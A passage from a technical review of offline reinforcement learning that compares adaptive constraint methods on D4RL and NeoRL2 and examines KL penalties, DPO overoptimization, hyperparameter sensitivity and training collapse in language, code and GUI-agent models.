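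In the three-action state at $c = 2$, a limit of −1 gives $k \approx 1.13$ and leaves the overestimated rare action with 15% of the probability. If its estimate doubles from 8 to 16, $k$ rises to about 2 and the action's share rises only to 19%. Under a fixed KL penalty of strength 2, the same doubling raised the share from 24% to 95%. Unlike a fixed penalty, a limit thus protects against growing errors, as long as the dual update keeps up with them.

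ACPO totalled 802.7 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, against 677.4 for TD3+BC and 798.3 for the best rival, a diffusion method. Two diffusion methods did better than ACPO in the ant mazes. Han and colleagues also used NeoRL2, a newer benchmark with delays, disturbances and limited data, whose tasks include controlling blood glucose and a fusion reactor. Of the seven baselines they list, only TD3+BC had a higher total than plain behaviour cloning (448.6 against 435.0), which suggests that methods developed on D4RL may not carry over to these tasks. ACPO totalled 512.2 and came first on four of the seven datasets, though with only three seeds.

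One experiment tested whether adapting $\lambda$ matters by comparing ACPO on six datasets with three fixed settings, $k = 0$, $k = 1$ and either $k = 200$ or $k = 1{,}000$. ACPO did best, but the experiment included no fixed setting between a KL penalty and almost pure imitation, where a good constant may well lie.

### The settings that adaptive methods add

ACPO uses a limit, $\varepsilon$, instead of a strength, and the limit differs between environments. On D4RL it is −5.0 for hopper, −0.7 for walker2d, −1.0 for the kitchen tasks and −0.2 for half-cheetah and the ant mazes. On NeoRL2 it ranges from −0.5 to −10, and the temperature is five times higher than on D4RL. Han and colleagues don't say how they chose these values. One limit covers several datasets for each robot, so the method adapts to data quality, but someone still has to set the limit for each new environment.

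A minimum log-probability for actions is hard to carry over between tasks because log-probability has no common scale. If recorded actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each dimension, their average log-probability density is about −0.6 in three dimensions and −1.3 in six. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages are 2.7 and 5.3. In six dimensions, a minimum of −0.2 would therefore be above the recorded actions' own average in the first case and well below it in the second. The choice of behaviour model also matters. On two walker2d datasets, replacing the usual normal distribution with a more flexible generative model clearly lowered scores, because that model did not give unrecorded actions a low enough probability.

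ASPC adds five settings, namely the starting $\alpha$, its learning rate, the decay of that rate, the interval between outer updates, and a smoothing factor for changes in value. A starting $\alpha$ of 10 hurt performance on the hand tasks, and the best learning rate varied by domain. The second term of the outer loss also brings back some dependence on reward scale, because as written it quadruples if all rewards double, while the first term stays the same.

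Tan and colleagues describe no separate datasets for choosing these settings, so they probably used the same 39 datasets for tuning and testing. The closest test on new tasks used ten ant-maze tasks from OGBench, where ASPC averaged 68.4 and ReBRAC 53.5, but these resemble mazes already in D4RL. Neither paper follows the Atari practice of tuning on some tasks and reporting results on others.

Both adaptive methods tend to keep the policy close to the data early in training and loosen the constraint later, as Guo and colleagues' shrinking penalty did on a fixed schedule. This suits a critic that becomes more reliable as it trains, but it would not suit KL-Control on Atari, where the estimates got worse over time. Neither method would detect that failure directly. If a critic lowers all its values together, the policy's choices don't change, so ACPO's limit still holds and $\lambda$ stays the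 same. ASPC compares two policies under the same critic, so it doesn't measure how far the critic has drifted.

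## Offline training of language models with a KL penalty

KL penalties are now most often used to train language models. A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then on example answers. The second step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The next stage often uses comparisons, in which a person or another model has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. If the comparisons are fixed and nobody rates the answers the model writes during training, this is offline reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, an answer is an action, and each episode lasts one step.

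### From comparisons to a policy

The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. A judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the comparisons, then maximises that reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a prior, usually the SFT model. The regularisation strength $\beta$ is the same as $c$ in KL-control.

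Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but needs no reward model. The best KL-penalised policy is the prior times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain that DPO solves this formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{p(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

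Both answers have the same prompt, so the $Z$ term cancels in the difference between their rewards. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{p(y_w|x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{p(y_l|x)}$$

The margin $m$ starts at zero, where the policy equals the prior and predicts a 50% chance for each answer. To predict 90%, the margin must reach $2.2/\beta$, which is 44 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 439 at $\beta = 0.005$. If the whole change came from one answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words), the average token's probability would change by a factor of 3 at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 60,000 at $\beta = 0.005$.

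The derivation applies the KL penalty to every possible answer, but the loss compares $\pi$ with $p$ only on recorded ones. If each pair has a single label, the loss also keeps falling as $m$ grows, whatever $\beta$ is. The gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$, so a larger $\beta$ makes the gradient shrink at a smaller margin but does not limit the margin. IPO, a variant, addresses this with a loss that is smallest at a fixed margin.

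### What differs from games and robots

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, so there is no next state and no value estimate bootstraps from another. It therefore needs no discount factor or target network. Its prior is also much stronger than a clone of an Atari player. In the 2019 dialogue trial, which bootstrapped word by word, no trained bot matched the rated quality of its prior, whereas DPO often beats its prior for at least part of training.

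Coverage is worse, because the data typically contain only two of the enormous number of possible answers to a prompt. The prior may also be a different policy from the one that produced the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4. A model that stays close to its prior may then not be close to the data, and guarantees that assume the prior produced the data no longer apply.

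### Quality that rises and then falls

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tried seven values of $\beta$ with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the prior increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with weak penalties did best after about a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model moved further from its prior and got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

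The win rates roughly follow $d(a - b\ln d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve comes from earlier work on RLHF with a separate reward model, and it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in win rate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the location of the peak must depend on the number of comparisons used to fit the reward, so a limit on KL divergence that suits one dataset may not suit a larger one.

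Huang and colleagues varied the penalty and the length of training together, on the same summarisation task, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows win rates at the end of training, averaged over three seeds, for DPO and their own method, which uses a chi-squared penalty.

| Strength $\beta$ | Epochs | DPO | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
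| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The first row is a standard setup for DPO. Weakening the penalty tenfold ruined the model within one epoch, and training for longer at the standard strength also lowered performance by 18 points. The chi-squared method was far less sensitive. Huang and colleagues report no results here for $\beta$ above 0.05, so the table doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have kept DPO stable for four epochs.

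Barla and colleagues found the same rise and fall in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They propose PEPO, which splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. It scores an answer by the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after an adjustment for each prompt. This resembles KL-Control's minimum over dropout masks, but PEPO applies its minimum only when generating text, so the pessimism can't build up over successive training updates. With two or three parts, depending on the model, the win rate rose and then levelled off. Splitting the data further hurt two of the models, because each policy had less data to train on.

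### How much tuning DPO needs

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a grid of learning rates and $\beta$ values on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by 295 Elo points, so the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points. If that figure is for the best setting, the worst setting ended about 119 points below the SFT model.

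Good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets, and they also depended on the goal. At 4 billion parameters, the best settings for chat benchmarks used a learning rate of 0.0000004, while the best for tests of knowledge and reasoning used one five times higher, both with $\beta = 0.01$. Choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss worked poorly, averaging 0.62 on the chat benchmarks on a scale where 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst. Barla and colleagues also found that stopping at the lowest validation loss selected a suboptimal checkpoint.

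Chatbot developers can at least test candidates more easily than a hospital can, by generating answers and having another model judge them. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings of candidates were already useful after 20–30% of training. Ranking them this early saves computation, but a run that looks good then could still collapse later.

In other studies, sensitivity ranges from severe to almost none. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 DPO settings on agents that handle customer requests, and one of them cut the score on banking tasks to 0.01. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), the learning rate and $\beta$ made only modest differences. The task was to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and each comparison contained both the right and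 the wrong label, which left little room for extrapolation error.

A strong KL penalty worked best in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026). Accuracy and return both rose with $\beta$, and at $\beta = 3.0$, DPO matched CQL's 92% accuracy in about half as many steps. The reference policy was a well-trained behaviour clone, so staying close to it did little harm.

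### How DPO can fail without a critic

Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The dataset compares the first two answers twice, and each wins once. If the prior gives these two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. A policy with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% therefore has the same loss as one with 1%, 1% and 98%, although the third answer never appears in the data. Which policy training produces depends on how the network generalises, as does the value Q-learning assigns to an action missing from its data.

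They also trained a small network on a tree of decisions with only one comparison. DPO and the other two losses moved substantial probability to unrecorded paths at $\beta$ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, though DPO's results varied a lot between runs.

The loss depends only on a difference, so the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers can fall together. In the tool-calling study, checking whether the preferred answers had become less likely than under the prior identified bad checkpoints better than the margin or the accuracy on comparisons did. But Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, and got worse only after a larger fall. Some fall in probability is normal if the prior was fine-tuned on the preferred answers, because almost any move away from that prior makes them less likely on average.

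Rafailov and colleagues also suggest that DPO involves a hidden form of bootstrapping. A language model's outputs can be read as Q-values for the next token. These Q-values satisfy an equation containing the same soft value as KL-control, which includes tokens that never appear in the data. However, the equation describes the trained policy, and DPO never computes a training target from the value of a later token. The equation alone therefore doesn't show that errors in one update carry into the next.

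### Code models that peak and collapse

Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, trained code models offline with neither a critic nor a KL penalty. Their data were 8,321 recorded Python submissions to 609 programming problems. A submission that passed all its tests had a reward of 1, one that failed them −0.1, and one that did not compile −1. They put the submissions in groups of four, with at least one correct and one incorrect program in each. The advantage $\hat A$ compares a program's reward with those of the other three, and the loss is the average of

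$$-\hat A \,\ln \pi(y|x)$$

The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. Each row shows the best learning rate for that model, and training lasted ten epochs.

| Model | Learning rate | Before | Peak (epoch) | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.00003 | 0 | 48 (4) | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.00003 | 13 | 54 (2) | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.00001 | 64 | 79 (1) | 0 |
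| DeepSeek 1.3B | 0.000002 | 56 | 57 (5) | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 0.00002 | 3 | 34 (4) | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.00003 | 0 | 9 (1) | 0 |

For the smallest Qwen model, the learning rate mainly affected when performance peaked. At a rate of 0.000002, the model scored 0 throughout. As the rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.00005, the peak moved from the eighth epoch to the second, and each of these runs ended well below its peak. The base model mattered as much as the learning rate. CodeLlama never scored above 9%, while DeepSeek 1.3B started at 56% and hardly improved at any learning rate.

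Some of the gains may have little to do with better programming. In two published examples, the untrained Qwen 0.5B repeated the problem and then produced unrelated text, so its rise from 0 may partly reflect learning to reply with code at all. Each peak is also the best of ten test scores, and a second run of the 0.5B model at the same learning rate peaked at 42 instead of 48.

Anand and colleagues link the collapse to the model's log-probabilities for recorded tokens, whose variance changed during training while the variance of the advantages stayed constant. The log-probability variance ended below 0.12 at learning rates of 0.000001 or less, and reached about 3,200 and 4,100 in two runs that collapsed to zero. In the most successful runs it started low and rose later, and runs where it stayed low did not improve. A rising variance therefore accompanies both learning and collapse. They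 did not try to limit the variance, so its rise could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

One possible cause is that the loss for an incorrect program with a negative advantage falls without limit as the program's probability approaches zero. In online training, the model would soon stop generating that program, so the loss would stop pushing its probability down, but in offline training the same program comes back every epoch. Anand and colleagues measured the gap between the model's score for its highest-scoring token and its score for the recorded token. The gap started near zero and usually grew faster for incorrect programs. When they switched to new submissions for the same problems, the gap returned to near zero and the 0.5B model improved from 42% to 46%, but further training on the new submissions brought the model down to 1%.

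Adding the usual KL penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, might not prevent this. Removing an answer that has a probability of one half under the prior adds only 0.69 nats to the penalty, but lowers the loss without limit. The penalty would, however, discourage the model from moving that probability to answers that are unlikely under the prior. Anand and colleagues did not test a KL penalty.

### A small penalty for agents that use screens

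*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to operate phones and websites from screenshots. Its reinforcement learning used 40,000 recorded steps and never ran an app or a website. At each recorded screen, the current model proposed eight actions, and a program scored them against the recorded action. The training was therefore offline only in its states, so the model could correct overvalued actions by trying them. The remaining problem is that several actions may be right, but only the recorded one earns the reward.

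The table gives two scores for a 3-billion-parameter model at each of four penalty strengths. The first is the share of recorded phone steps the model got right, and the second is the share of whole tasks it completed in AndroidWorld, an interactive test.

| KL coefficient | Recorded steps | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 20.0% |

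A small penalty was best on both. The AndroidWorld scores are consistent with a test of 115 tasks. If so, the small penalty beat no penalty by only four tasks, which could be chance. The training curves are stronger evidence. Training reward rose about equally with and without the penalty, but without it the model's choices became much less varied and its test scores fell.

Yang and colleagues also compared the offline and online scores of training checkpoints, and found a correlation of 0.89 with a penalty and 0.63 without. An offline score that predicts online success can replace online trials in tuning. However, the reported p-values imply only about 14 checkpoints in each group, so the difference between the correlations is uncertain.

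Their theory explains why a penalty could have this effect. For a task of $H$ steps, the chance of success is at least

$$1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

where $M$ is the average probability of the recorded action, $\eta$ that of other valid actions, and $C$ a measure of how far the agent drifts from the recorded screens. $M$ predicts success well only if $C$ and $\eta$ stay stable, and a KL limit restricts both. $C$ is at least 1, so for a 20-step task the bound is above zero only if more than 95% of actions are valid. It supports the direction of the effect but says little about its size.

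### Why reasoning training often drops the penalty

Many projects that train models on mathematics and similar problems leave out the KL term. Yang and colleagues say that doing so often helps, and they give efficiency as one reason for it, since the penalty requires running the prior alongside the model. Their bound suggests why leaving the term out may be safe. Each solution counts as a single step, and the checker accepts every correct answer, so $H = 1$ and $\eta = 0$. The model also learns from scores on its own answers, so a penalty mainly holds it near a starting point it is supposed to improve on.

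These reasons don't apply to a fixed set of comparisons, where nobody checks the answers that the model comes to favour. Some offline methods loosen the penalty anyway. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes ε-DPO, which relaxes the penalty during training, but also notes that performance commonly peaks and then falls as the divergence grows. In Mahadik and colleagues' grid, the best $\beta$ at 4 billion parameters was 0.01, rather than the standard 0.05, so a weak penalty can work if the learning rate and the length of training suit it.

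### What carries over from games and robots

DPO and the code models have no critic, so their collapse cannot come from value estimates that diverge through bootstrapping. The lower discount factors and layer-normalised critics that helped on the robots don't apply to them. Conversely, DPO's collapse at low $\beta$ doesn't show that a larger $c$ would have stabilised KL-Control on Atari, where pessimistic targets probably lowered the value estimates, which in turn lowered later targets.

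The closest parallel is Ostrovski and colleagues' forked tandem experiment on Atari, where the copied agent lost the ability to play even without bootstrapping. In both cases, the training signal covered only recorded actions, and the network's outputs for other actions depended on how it generalised. Remedies for that problem, such as wider coverage, pessimism about poorly covered actions and fresh data from the current policy, do carry over.
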